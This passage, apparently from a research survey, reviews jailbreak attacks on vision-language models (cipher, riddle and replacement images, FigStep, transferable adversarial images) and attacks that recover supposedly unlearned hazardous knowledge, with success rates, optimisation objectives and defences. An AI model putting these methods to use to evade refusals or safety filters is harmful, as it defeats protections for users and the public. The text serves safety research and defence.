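For the last three, the researchers replaced up to four harmful terms in the typed request with placeholders, which the model had to fill in from the pictures. They also built text-only versions for comparison. The text cipher used nonsense words and a typed key, and the riddles were written out. Both replacement attacks shared one text version, with sentences that used a harmless word in place of a harmful one.

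The requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and the main tests used 159 of them. Three language models graded each reply as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. The majority grade counted, or the lowest if there was no majority. The judges agreed unanimously on 84.3% of 3,975 replies, and only 24 of their disagreements were between refusal and full compliance. (Two of the three judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also among the six models under test, which isn't ideal.)

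The table gives the percentage of requests for which at least one of five attempts succeeded. Success normally meant full compliance, but an appendix describes a rule for text replacement that also counts partial compliance, so the text replacement rates may be slightly too high.

| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-235B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
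| Cipher in text | 10.7 | 5.7 | 15.1 | 89.3 | 86.8 | 84.9 |
| Cipher in pictures | 40.9 | 8.2 | 14.5 | 97.5 | 86.2 | 87.4 |
| Replacement in text | 8.1 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 58.8 | 29.5 | 39.0 |
| Object replacement in pictures | 4.1 | 11.5 | 45.6 | 52.0 | 35.6 | 41.1 |
| Text replacement in pictures | 12.9 | 14.4 | 48.6 | 32.8 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Riddle in text | 39.6 | 24.5 | not reported | 67.9 | 51.6 | 62.3 |
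| Riddle in pictures | 13.8 | 13.2 | 6.3 | 52.2 | 29.6 | 38.4 |
| FigStep | 45.9 | 3.8 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 49.1 | 11.3 |

Success rates varied far more between models than between attacks. GPT-5.2 resisted all the picture attacks fairly well, and 11 of the 13 visual cipher requests it complied with were for misinformation. Gemini 3 Flash complied with nearly every visual cipher request. The older FigStep attack barely worked on four of the models, but on Claude Haiku 4.5 it succeeded more often than any of the four new attacks.

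Picture attacks were more effective than their text versions in 11 of the table's 23 comparisons. Riddles always worked better in text.

### Does safety training carry over from text to pictures?

Azulay and colleagues attribute their results to a cross-modality alignment gap, in which safety training on text does not automatically extend to the same intent conveyed by a picture. Gong and colleagues had explained FigStep in much the same way. Training on captions teaches a VLM to produce visual tokens with the right meaning, but not to refuse. Refusal comes mostly from safety training on text, where harmful wording produces internal patterns that lead to a refusal. A picture might convey the same meaning without producing those patterns strongly enough to cause a refusal.

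The cipher is the best test of this idea because its text and image versions used the same requests, the same number of decoy words and nearly the same instructions. But it's only informative for models that refuse the text version. Gemini 3 Flash and the two Qwen models complied with at least 84% of text ciphers, so they refused too few to show whether refusal carries over to images.

Of the remaining three models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 shows a large gap. It complied with 17 of 159 requests in text and 65 in pictures. Its compliance rose from 2 to 24 of the 33 cybercrime requests but did not change for misinformation. GPT-5.2 complied with four more requests in pictures than in text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one fewer. Text safety training therefore seems to carry over to pictures quite well in some models. Claude's gap may also have a narrower cause, since its developer, Anthropic, may have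 trained it specifically to refuse text ciphers because they are a well-known jailbreak.

Pictures more than doubled the success rate of the replacement attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro compared with text. This is weaker evidence, because a scene and a sentence don't give the model the same clues.

Success rates can also hide a model's weaker tendency to refuse picture requests if it often misunderstands the pictures. Claude refused 37.9% of attempts with text riddles and only 25.8% with picture riddles, which fits the theory. But it misunderstood 67.8% of the picture riddles, compared with 37.1% of the text riddles, so fewer picture attacks succeeded overall. Azulay and colleagues warn that such attacks may become more effective as models get better at interpreting images, though this could also help models recognise harmful requests.

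### Vision training can weaken refusals too

A different explanation is that a language model loses some of its safety training when developers teach it to use images. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues, 2024) compared three VLMs with the language models they were built from: LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat. The researchers asked each model 40 harmful questions, both alone and with each of four known jailbreak texts, and also gave the VLMs either a relevant picture or a plain white one. They labelled all 1,800 answers by hand.

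All three VLMs gave more harmful answers than the language models they were built on. LLaVA produced 27.5% more harmful content than Vicuna with the jailbreak texts and 6% more without them. A relevant picture made harmful answers more common when the question came alone, but with a jailbreak text, the white picture led to more of them.

A white picture conveys no harmful meaning, so the cross-modality gap can't easily explain that result. Pantazopoulos and colleagues think the later training on images included too few examples of refusal, so the models forgot part of their safety training. They didn't test this directly, and they never ran the VLMs without a picture, so they can't separate forgetting from the effect of having an image in the input.

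FigStep's results on MiniGPT-4 show that forgetting can't be the whole explanation. MiniGPT-4's developers trained only the connection between the vision encoder and the language model and left LLaMA-2's weights unchanged, so the language model could not have forgotten anything. The VLM still refused most typed requests on the seven sensitive topics, but FigStep got past those refusals.

### What a picture changes inside the model

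Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that adding a blank image to harmful text raised the jailbreak success rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28.13% on one dataset. The model's weights were the same with and without the image, so the mere presence of an image can weaken refusals.

Earlier researchers had proposed that a picture stops the model from detecting that a request is harmful. Gong and colleagues' analysis of FigStep was consistent with this. They plotted LLaVA's and MiniGPT-4's final-layer vectors in two dimensions, and harmless and forbidden questions formed separate groups as typed text but overlapped as FigStep pictures. However, CogVLM's vectors overlapped in every format, and a two-dimensional plot can easily hide a difference that exists in thousands of dimensions.

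Wei and colleagues think the model usually detects the harm but still fails to refuse. They kept the harmful request in the text, added related pictures, and compared the model's internal vectors for three kinds of input: harmless requests, harmful requests it refused, and harmful requests it answered. A simple classifier could separate all three almost perfectly using vectors from the middle and later layers. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about danger or illegality, which suggests the model had detected the harm.

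They then measured how far a picture moves the model towards answering. Let $h(x)$ be the vector at one layer for the last token of an input $x$, and let $x'$ be the same input without its picture. Let $\mu_{\text{jail}}$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ be the average vectors for harmful requests the model answered and refused. The jailbreak direction $d$ and the shift $s$ are

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{jail}} - \mu_{\text{ref}}}{\|\mu_{\text{jail}} - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|}, \qquad s(x) = \big(h(x) - h(x')\big)\cdot d .$$

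The difference $h(x) - h(x')$ is the whole change caused by the picture, and $s$ is the part of that change in the direction from refusing to answering. If a picture moves the vector by 10 units in total and by 4 units along $d$, the normalised shift is 0.4. Wei and colleagues typically found values above 0.3 for successful jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless inputs. As they removed noise from a harmful picture, both the shift and the success rate rose.

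Some of this is close to true by construction, since the direction comes from comparing answered requests with refused ones. The interventions are more convincing. When the researchers moved the vectors for refused requests along the jailbreak direction, LLaVA answered 67.7% to 80.1% of those requests. Removing the shift made jailbreaks less common.

Azulay and colleagues' internal measurements partly support the cross-modality theory. In Qwen3-VL-32B, they located a refusal direction by comparing harmful and harmless prompts. Harmful text activated it most strongly in the later layers and harmful pictures less so, as the theory predicts. But the replacement attacks lowered the activation much further, in both text and pictures. Disguising a request therefore seems to matter more than showing it in a picture, at least in this model.

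The model still represented the dangerous meaning despite the disguise. Azulay and colleagues used 20 scenes with dangerous objects, and edited copies with harmless ones, to estimate which words were most prominent at each layer of a smaller Qwen3-VL model. Even after the edit, words for dangerous things remained prominent in the later layers, and harmless words recovered only at the end. They suggest that the dangerous meaning emerges too late for the model's refusal mechanism to respond. They call this preliminary, and the two measurements come from models of different sizes.

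These experiments support a weaker version of the cross-modality gap. Putting a harmful request in a picture can make refusal less likely even when the model has detected the harm, but so can vision training, a blank image, or disguising the request well in text.

### Defences and newer commercial models

Wei and colleagues turned their measurement into a defence called JRS-Rem. When the normalised shift exceeds 0.2, JRS-Rem subtracts the part along the jailbreak direction before the model begins its answer. On harmful text paired with a related picture and harmful keywords, this cut the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 84.9% to 12.4%. The model's accuracy on a set of science questions stayed at 64.0%. AdaShield, a defence that adds protective instructions to the prompt, cut the attack success rate to 29.0% but also reduced science accuracy to 39.5%.

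JRS-Rem was less reliable when the harmful meaning was in the picture and not in the text. On one dataset of such requests, the attack success rate fell only from 67.0% to 35.3% on LLaVA, though it fell below 10% on two other VLMs. The defence also needs access to the model's internal vectors, does nothing against text-only jailbreaks, and has not been tested on models above 19 billion parameters.

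An output filter doesn't have to interpret the picture, because it checks only the model's answer. Azulay and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard-Stream, a small safety classifier with 0.6 billion parameters, on answers to their visual cipher. It flagged most of the harmful answers and rarely flagged refusals. This looks like the most practical defence for a company that controls its own service, because the company doesn't have to predict the next visual disguise.

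Developers' reports on newer models contain less about image jailbreaks. The vision tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) use forbidden requests that combine text and images. Astra generally gave safe answers more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, apart from a statistically insignificant decline on hate. The card also reports greater resistance to jailbreaks when the model was tested without the filters that protect the public service. Half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so the improvement probably extends beyond familiar attacks. But the card's description of these tests doesn't mention pictures, and the vision tests don't appear to involve ciphers or other disguises.

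Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, so a newer model is not necessarily safer. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved its behaviour. That result covers harmful requests in general, and Claude Haiku 4.5's failures on FigStep and the visual cipher suggest that Anthropic's newer models need separate tests with pictures.

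## Whether an adversarial image works on other models (2024)

To tune an image by gradient, an attacker needs the model's weights, and the companies behind commercial chat assistants don't publish theirs. The obvious way round this is to tune the image on an open model and then use it on the closed one. Researchers call this a transfer attack. If it works, every open VLM is a tool for attacking closed ones. If it fails, pixel attacks mainly threaten models whose weights are public. (There are other routes. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) describes a way to find adversarial images without the weights, though its transfer tests covered only InstructBLIP, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4.)

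In early 2024, Niu and colleagues reported that their images also jailbroke several VLMs not used to tune them, but a much larger study later that year found almost no transfer. Earlier results had given good reason to expect transfer. Pictures altered to fool one image classifier often fool others, and text jailbreaks tuned on open language models had worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Bard.

### More than 40 models

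In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they built. Most belong to Prismatic, a family that combines different vision encoders, language models and training data. This let the researchers check whether attacks transferred more easily between models that shared a particular component.

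They used essentially the same objective as Niu and colleagues, but summed it over every attacked model $m$ as well as every request $q_n$ and target answer $a_n$, and minimised

$$L(x) = -\sum_{m}\sum_{n} \log p_m(a_n \mid q_n, x),$$

where $p_m$ is model $m$'s probability for the answer. Each image went through 50,000 steps, a hundred times the limit in Carlini and colleagues' attack. The requests came from three datasets, the largest with 48,000 training examples on 51 harmful topics.

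The researchers scored answers more strictly than most earlier studies did. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, rated answers to new requests from 1 to 5, giving high ratings only to answers that were both harmful and useful to the person asking. They rescaled the ratings to 0–100% and compared each tuned image with the picture it started from. They also measured the probability of the target answers. They dropped two automatic safety classifiers whose results often differed from their own judgement.

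The researchers tuned each image on one of 30 VLMs. Every image jailbroke the VLM it was tuned on, usually within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. None worked on any other VLM, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model.

Tuning an image on several models at once did not help it work on other models, though this approach had helped with text attacks and attacks on image classifiers. The researchers tuned one image on each of three groups of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, in about as many tuning steps as a single model needed, but failed on every model outside the group.

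Schaeffer et al. suspect that Niu et al.'s contrary result comes from scoring. Niu et al. counted a reply as a success if it didn't open with a known refusal phrase, so nonsense could count, and they didn't report how often the models complied without an attack. Niu et al.'s success rate on LLaVA was about 25%, roughly what Schaeffer et al.'s VLMs scored with no attack. When Schaeffer et al. gave LLaVA one of Niu et al.'s example requests without an image, it wrote nearly the same harmful answer. This objection looks convincing, at least for LLaVA.

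### The exceptions

Adversarial images did transfer between very closely related models. The researchers started with a VLM that joins CLIP to the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and was trained for one epoch (one pass through the training data). An image tuned on this model raised that model's score to about 87.5%.

The image kept a good part of its effect on three VLMs that had started from identical weights, including the same random projector, and had trained on the same data plus one or two extra datasets. Scores rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%.

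They also tried the attack on later checkpoints of the original model, saved as training continued on the same data. The effect was largest after 1.25 and 1.5 epochs and faded with further training. After three epochs the score was about 40%, compared with roughly 30% without an attack.

The image had no effect on a VLM that differed from the attacked model only in the order of training. Its projector was trained alone before joint training with the language model, while the attacked model used joint training from the start. This gave the projector a different starting point for joint training, which suggests that the projector matters a lot for transfer.

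Finally, the researchers tuned an image on eight of these closely related VLMs and used it to attack a ninth. This worked almost as well as a direct attack on the target, except when the target was the VLM with the separately trained projector. Tuning on two similar models helped less than tuning on eight. An attacker can therefore make an image that transfers well, but only with a collection of near-copies of the target, which outsiders don't have for a commercial model.

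### Shared inputs and private representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, which is that models trained on similar data learn to give similar outputs for the same input, but their internal vectors can differ completely. An attack on the shared input should therefore transfer between models, while an attack on the internal vectors should not.

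They prove this for a simple case. Suppose a model turns an input $x$ into an internal vector $\phi(x)$ with $H$ numbers, and outputs $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second model stores the same information in a rotated form, with internal vector $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and output weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is a rotation. The rotations cancel, so the two models give the same output for every input, and any change to $x$ changes both outputs equally.

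Now add a vector $\delta$ directly to the internal vector of each model. The first output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. The strongest attack on the first model points along $w$, and the share of its effect that carries over is

$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2}.$$

For a random rotation, $R$ is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average absolute value is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. A visual token in the smaller LLaVA-1.5 has $H = 4{,}096$ numbers, so this average is a little over 1%.

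The proof by itself would predict that image jailbreaks transfer, because pixels are also a shared input. Gupta and colleagues avoid that conclusion by treating text as a VLM's real input and a picture as something closer to a disturbance of its internal vectors, since each projector converts pictures in its own way. This is an analogy, and it has to be supported by experiments.

Some of their experiments do support it. They compared the vectors that VLMs produce just after the projector for 100 test images, and no two of the models they could compare produced similar vectors. When they tuned those vectors directly instead of the pixels, the attack worked on other VLMs, although an attacker can't upload such vectors to a chat assistant. Text suffixes tuned on two Prismatic VLMs also transferred to some of the 14 others, with success rates from 0% to 100%.

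The contrast between related and unrelated models was clearest with soft prompts. Those tuned on one language model mostly failed on unrelated models with vectors of the same length, but they transferred well among 13 versions of one 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The researchers made these versions by fine-tuning the model on three datasets and saving checkpoints. The versions' internal vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means the same direction), compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

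The projector probably isn't the only reason image jailbreaks fail to transfer. Another group had found the same failure between Chameleon models, which process images and text together from the start and have no LLaVA-style projector. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these models' image representations differ too, but they didn't test any such models.

### An attack that needs only the vision encoder

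A year before Schaeffer and colleagues' study, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in pieces*, had jailbroken two VLMs without using either one's language model. They took a target picture $x_{\text{target}}$ that showed a forbidden subject, as an object, as written words or as both. They then tuned a harmless-looking picture $x$ until CLIP's output for the two was nearly the same:

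$$\min_x \; \| E(x) - E(x_{\text{target}}) \|_2 ,$$

where $E$ is the vision encoder. A vague typed question about whatever the picture shows completes the attack. Tuning one image took 10 to 15 minutes on a modest graphics processor.

The test covered eight kinds of forbidden content and 6,400 queries, and three volunteers judged whether the answers were harmful. Images that imitated a harmful picture succeeded about 85 to 87% of the time on LLaVA and 60 to 63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. Images that imitated CLIP's encoding of harmful text succeeded less than 1% of the time. The researchers attributed this to the gap between the regions where CLIP places pictures and text.

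This doesn't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, because the two attacks have different goals. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted an image that makes a model comply with any harmful request typed next to it. Shayegani and colleagues used the image to supply the harmful subject, much as FigStep does, and hid that subject from human viewers. Both models they attacked use CLIP, and each model's projector was already trained to interpret CLIP's output for ordinary pictures. Tuning an image through a whole VLM doesn't necessarily keep the encoder's output within the range produced by ordinary pictures, which may be why sharing an encoder didn't help the attack transfer in the later study. The studies also measured success differently, since the volunteers judged whether an answer was harmful, not whether it would help anyone.

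### Transfer to commercial models

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on a conjecture by Schaeffer and colleagues that an image has so many adjustable values that tuning exploits quirks of one model. Its attack, UltraBreak, restricts the search. It randomly shifts, rotates and resizes the image during tuning, penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and rewards any output close in meaning to the target rather than requiring exact wording. The finished images contain patterns that look like text.

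UltraBreak tuned a single image on Qwen2-VL-7B. It also rewords the typed request to push the model towards complying, so the image's effect is the difference between the results with the rewording alone and those with both. The table gives success rates in percent on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, as judged by a language model.

| Target model | No attack | Rewording only | Rewording and image |
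|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 35.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4 | 91.2 | 92.9 |

The image added almost nothing on LLaVA-1.6 but made a large difference on the other three models. The attack therefore transferred between separately trained VLMs, which Schaeffer and colleagues had not managed to achieve. The text-like patterns may explain the transfer, since most VLMs can read text.

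The evidence for commercial models is weaker. Success rose from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. These percentages are consistent with a test of about 50 requests per model, which would mean the attack added only five to seven harmful answers on each. Cui and colleagues don't report results for the rewording alone on these models, so some of the gain may not come from the picture. They also left out the most harmful requests, and all three models are small and from earlier generations.

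*Defense-to-Attack* (2025) reports a bigger effect on Google's Gemini, using perturbations made on open VLMs. Success rates were above 45%, 38% and 53% on three sets of requests, compared with under 5% for a basic attack. These rates are for the whole attack, so they don't isolate the image's contribution.

Attacks seem to transfer more easily when they don't have to overcome a refusal. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) describes images that waste computing power by making a model produce needlessly long answers. Images made on Qwen2.5-VL-7B led GPT-4o to produce 23% more words, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 31% more, than an earlier attack of the same kind did. This shows that pixel changes can influence large commercial models, but not that they can jailbreak them.

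### Unlearned models as close relatives

An unlearned model starts from the original model's weights and is usually trained only briefly from there. Schaeffer and colleagues saw partial transfer between models related in this way, so an image tuned on the original might well keep working after unlearning.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test with images in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*. They optimized images on Qwen2-VL and tried them on versions of the model that they had fine-tuned with 3,927 safety examples. The table shows success rates in percent for the 7-billion-parameter model, grouped by which parts they fine-tuned.

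| Attack | Original model | Language model only | Language model and projector | Language model and encoder | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 15.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary adversarial image, limit 64/255 | 97.2 | 70.8 | 65.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Simulated Ensemble Attack | 99.7 | 93.1 | 92.6 | 89.2 | 86.5 |

Ordinary adversarial images still worked fairly well after changes to the language model and projector, but failed completely once the encoder changed. Wang and colleagues' attack adds random noise to the encoder's weights at every tuning step, so the image has to work on many slightly different encoders. Removing the noise cut the success rate on the fully fine-tuned model from 86.5% to 1.9%. The attack also uses typed text that pushes the model to comply.

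These rates come from checking replies for keywords, a lenient test. In a separate test that used the images without the added text, the share of toxic continuations from the fully fine-tuned model rose from 15% to 58%. The attack transferred poorly to GPT-4o and even to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same model family.

If unlearning behaves like this fine-tuning, an image tuned on the original model should often still work on the unlearned model when the developer doesn't change the vision encoder. But unlearning methods such as RMU deliberately change how the model handles forget-set questions, so the two models could be similar except on the questions the attack targets. The original model also answers those questions already, so there is little to gain from tuning an image on it.

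Text attacks transfer despite this. In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024) tuned text suffixes to draw forgotten answers from versions of Llama 3 that had unlearned facts about particular subjects. Suffixes tuned on the original model worked almost as well as those tuned on the unlearned versions, and in one setting slightly better.

Nobody appears to have published the equivalent test with images. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *SUA* that one perturbation can reveal forgotten content in images they didn't use to make it, but this is transfer to new inputs rather than to other models. Chen and colleagues include the same attack in their test framework.

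The missing experiment would be more useful for checking unlearning than for warning about attackers, because anyone who has the original model can ask it for the facts. A better version would tune the image on the public model before it was trained on the facts. Such an image couldn't contain the answers, so if it made the unlearned model answer correctly more often than chance, the facts must have survived in that model's weights.

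## Recovering unlearned knowledge from text-only models (2024 to 2025)

In 2024, three research groups attacked text-only language models, and each recovered some of the knowledge the models had supposedly unlearned. One group used soft prompts, the closest equivalent to an adversarial image for a text-only model.

### Hazardous knowledge that ten examples brought back

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced multiple-choice questions about facts that are related to weapons but aren't dangerous in themselves. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four choices, so guessing scores about 25%. The paper also introduced RMU, the method that replaces a model's internal vectors with noise.

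In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used the biology questions to test whether RMU and NPO remove knowledge or hide it. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, answered 64.4% of the questions correctly before unlearning, 29.9% after RMU and 29.5% after NPO. For comparison, they used DPO, a common safety training method, to train another copy to refuse hazardous questions. They counted the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer, even if the model would have refused. The refusal-trained copy scored only 27.9%, so a score near chance on this test doesn't show that a model has lost the knowledge.

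The table gives the percentage of biology questions each copy answered correctly under four of the attacks.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Removing one direction per layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Deleting a few critical weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Adding a text prefix | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

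The fine-tuning result is the strongest evidence that the knowledge remained, because ten examples from the retain set, which doesn't overlap with the hazardous material, couldn't teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions. By the earlier recovery-rate formula, this fine-tuning reversed 92% of the loss from RMU, 66% from NPO and 80% from refusal training. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, much as safety training does. NPO resisted recovery best, but it also did more damage, lowering the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 58.1% to 52.1%.

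The prefix is the attack most like an adversarial image, because it changes only the input. It also comes before the question, as an image usually does. GCG, which normally adds text after a question, had failed against RMU. Łucki and colleagues put the text before the question instead, to keep the model from recognising a hazardous topic and triggering RMU's noise. They tuned the prefix on only six questions, so it couldn't have contained the answers to the rest.

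The attack could still have made the model better at guessing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. An attack could therefore raise a score from 30% to the mid-40s by restoring the model's ability to guess well, without recovering any facts. Three of NPO's four results are no higher than that. RMU's scores of 61.6% and 64.7% are much harder to explain this way.

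Multiple-choice scores also don't measure whether a model can explain its answers. The RMU model writes gibberish when it detects a hazardous topic. Some prefixes restored fluent conversation, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that attacks on the input recovered much less than attacks on the model itself. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, which scored 70% on the biology questions before unlearning. Representation rerouting, which pushes the internal vectors for harmful topics away from their original directions, best balanced forgetting with general ability and lowered the score to 26%. The best of five text attacks raised this only to 28%, but the best of six attacks on the weights or internal vectors raised it to 66%. As few as 16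 steps of fine-tuning could undo the unlearning. A model that resists text attacks may therefore still contain nearly all the knowledge it was supposed to forget.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on the facts it was meant to forget would show very little about whether it had retained them, because it could learn them again. Counting the training steps doesn't solve this, since nobody knows how many steps would distinguish recovering the facts from relearning them.

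Deeb and Roger avoid the problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by retraining on one set of facts and testing a different set. They start with a strict definition of removal. Let $\theta$ be the original weights, $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, and $Y$ the answer to a question that nobody could guess from other facts. Unlearning has removed the answer if

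$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In their example, the World Health Organization began in 1948. If it had begun in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so the researchers estimate it with an attack:

1. They choose facts that reveal nothing about one another and divide them at random into two sets, $T$ and $V$.
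2. They make the model unlearn both sets.
3. They retrain it on $T$ alone.
4. They test it on $V$.

Knowing that Aidan Li was born in 1965 doesn't help anyone work out when Alla Nelles was born. If retraining a model on Li's birth year makes it answer correctly about Nelles, that answer must have come from the model's weights, because the attacker didn't supply it. Retraining can have this effect because the same unlearning procedure suppressed both sets of facts, and undoing the suppression for one set may undo it for the other.

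Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The facts came from the years of 20th-century events, MMLU, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. In each test, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. They used plain statements for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so the result didn't depend on one format.

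For facts learned in pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Guessing alone could give 30% or more, because this figure is a ratio of two accuracies, but it could not give 88%.

Two controls make the result more convincing. Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years that a model had never seen, then retrained it on four-fifths of them. It scored 31.2% on the rest, compared with 25% for guessing, so retraining did little to supply the missing answers. (The 31.2% is slightly generous because it was the best score they could get.) They also built a model that they knew still contained the facts after unlearning, by storing birthdays in the first half of its layers and applying unlearning only to the second half. Its accuracy was 35% after unlearning, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

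The attack mostly failed when the model had learned the invented birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning. The ratio stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, so guessing could account for most of it. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, in ways that are easier to reverse. MLLMU-Bench and CLEAR also use fine-tuning to teach VLMs about invented people, so unlearning may look more thorough on those benchmarks than it would for knowledge from pretraining. However, the evidence comes from a single dataset, and an earlier version that accidentally contained duplicate names gave the opposite result.

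A failed attack doesn't prove that unlearning removed the knowledge. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others.

### Recovering answers with soft prompts

Retraining changes a model's weights, which an image can't do. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) left the weights unchanged and added one, five or 20 adjustable vectors after each question. They tuned the vectors to make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to answer the question, in a chosen phrase that didn't include the answer. They used the same update as Qi and colleagues did on their panda picture, without the step that trims large changes.

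The main target was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On 55 questions about the books, the original model answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned one 3.6%. With a single vector shared by all the questions, the unlearned model reached 30.9%. A vector tuned on a quarter of the questions reached 28.6% on the rest. This second result is good evidence that the facts had survived in the weights, because the vector couldn't have supplied an answer, such as the name of Hagrid's spider, if it appeared in neither the tuning questions nor the target phrases.

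The scoring makes the recovery look more complete than it was. The original model had one attempt at each question, but under attack, a question counted as answered if the right keyword appeared at any of 100 tuning steps, even in text decoded from the model's intermediate layers. Counting only the normal output lowers the best result from 30.9% to 25.5%.

The attack was also barely better than asking repeatedly. Schwinn and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each question from the unlearned model without a soft prompt, and at least one reply was correct for 27.8% of questions. The soft prompts did make correct answers more frequent, with about 9.7% of individual replies correct when the attack produced the desired opening, compared with 3.6% for random sampling.

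A shared prompt with 20 vectors did worse than one with a single vector, and prompts tuned for individual questions did worse than shared ones. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, where the prompt becomes very good at producing the chosen opening but worse at drawing out the text that should follow.

Schwinn and colleagues also attacked models that had unlearned some of the invented authors in TOFU. The attack raised the overlap in wording with the correct answers from 0.28 to about 0.5 in models unlearned with gradient ascent, and from 0.26 to about 0.5 in those unlearned with gradient difference. These gains are harder to interpret, because overlap also rises when a damaged model starts writing normal sentences again. They didn't try the attack on a model that had never learned about the invented authors.

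### Why an image is a restricted soft prompt

The visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 already act as a soft prompt, and they enter the language model in the same sequence where Schwinn and colleagues inserted theirs. But an attacker can adjust visual tokens only by changing the image's pixels.

Let $g(x)$ be the 576 visual tokens that the encoder and projector produce from an image $x$, and let $L$ be the loss that the attacker wants to lower. Then

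$$\min_{e} L(e) \;\le\; \min_{x} L(g(x)) \;\le\; \min_{\|x-x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(g(x)).$$

The minimum on the left is over every sequence of 576 vectors, the one in the middle is over every image, and the one on the right is over images within the pixel limit $\epsilon$ of a starting picture $x_0$. Each set of options contains the next, so the best image can't beat the best soft prompt of the same length in the same position.

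Images can produce only a small fraction of all possible soft prompts, and a pixel limit reduces that fraction further. In the 7-billion-parameter version, 576 free vectors contain about 2.36 million adjustable numbers, while an image has 338,688. But Schwinn and colleagues got their best result with one vector, which has only 4,096 numbers, so an image probably has enough adjustable values. It is less certain that the encoder and projector can produce vectors with the right effect. Image jailbreaks show that they can produce vectors that suppress refusals, but undoing unlearning may require different ones.

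If no soft prompt of this length can bring out a fact, no image can either, but a successful soft prompt doesn't guarantee that any image will work. Nor does a failed image attack show that the fact is gone. The inequality also compares the best possible attacks, which a gradient search may not find. It doesn't fully apply to Qwen3-VL, whose encoder also feeds later layers of the language model, so an image has effects that a soft prompt at the input can't reproduce exactly.

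The argument also doesn't show where a recovered answer came from. If the attacker includes the answer in the target text, tuning can build it into a soft prompt or an image. Schwinn and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving answers out of the targets and testing on new questions. For the same reason, Che and colleagues tuned each attack to work on any question. A 2025 experiment tested whether one image perturbation could recover unlearned facts, and a 2026 study added the retain-only control.

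### Models that never learned the facts

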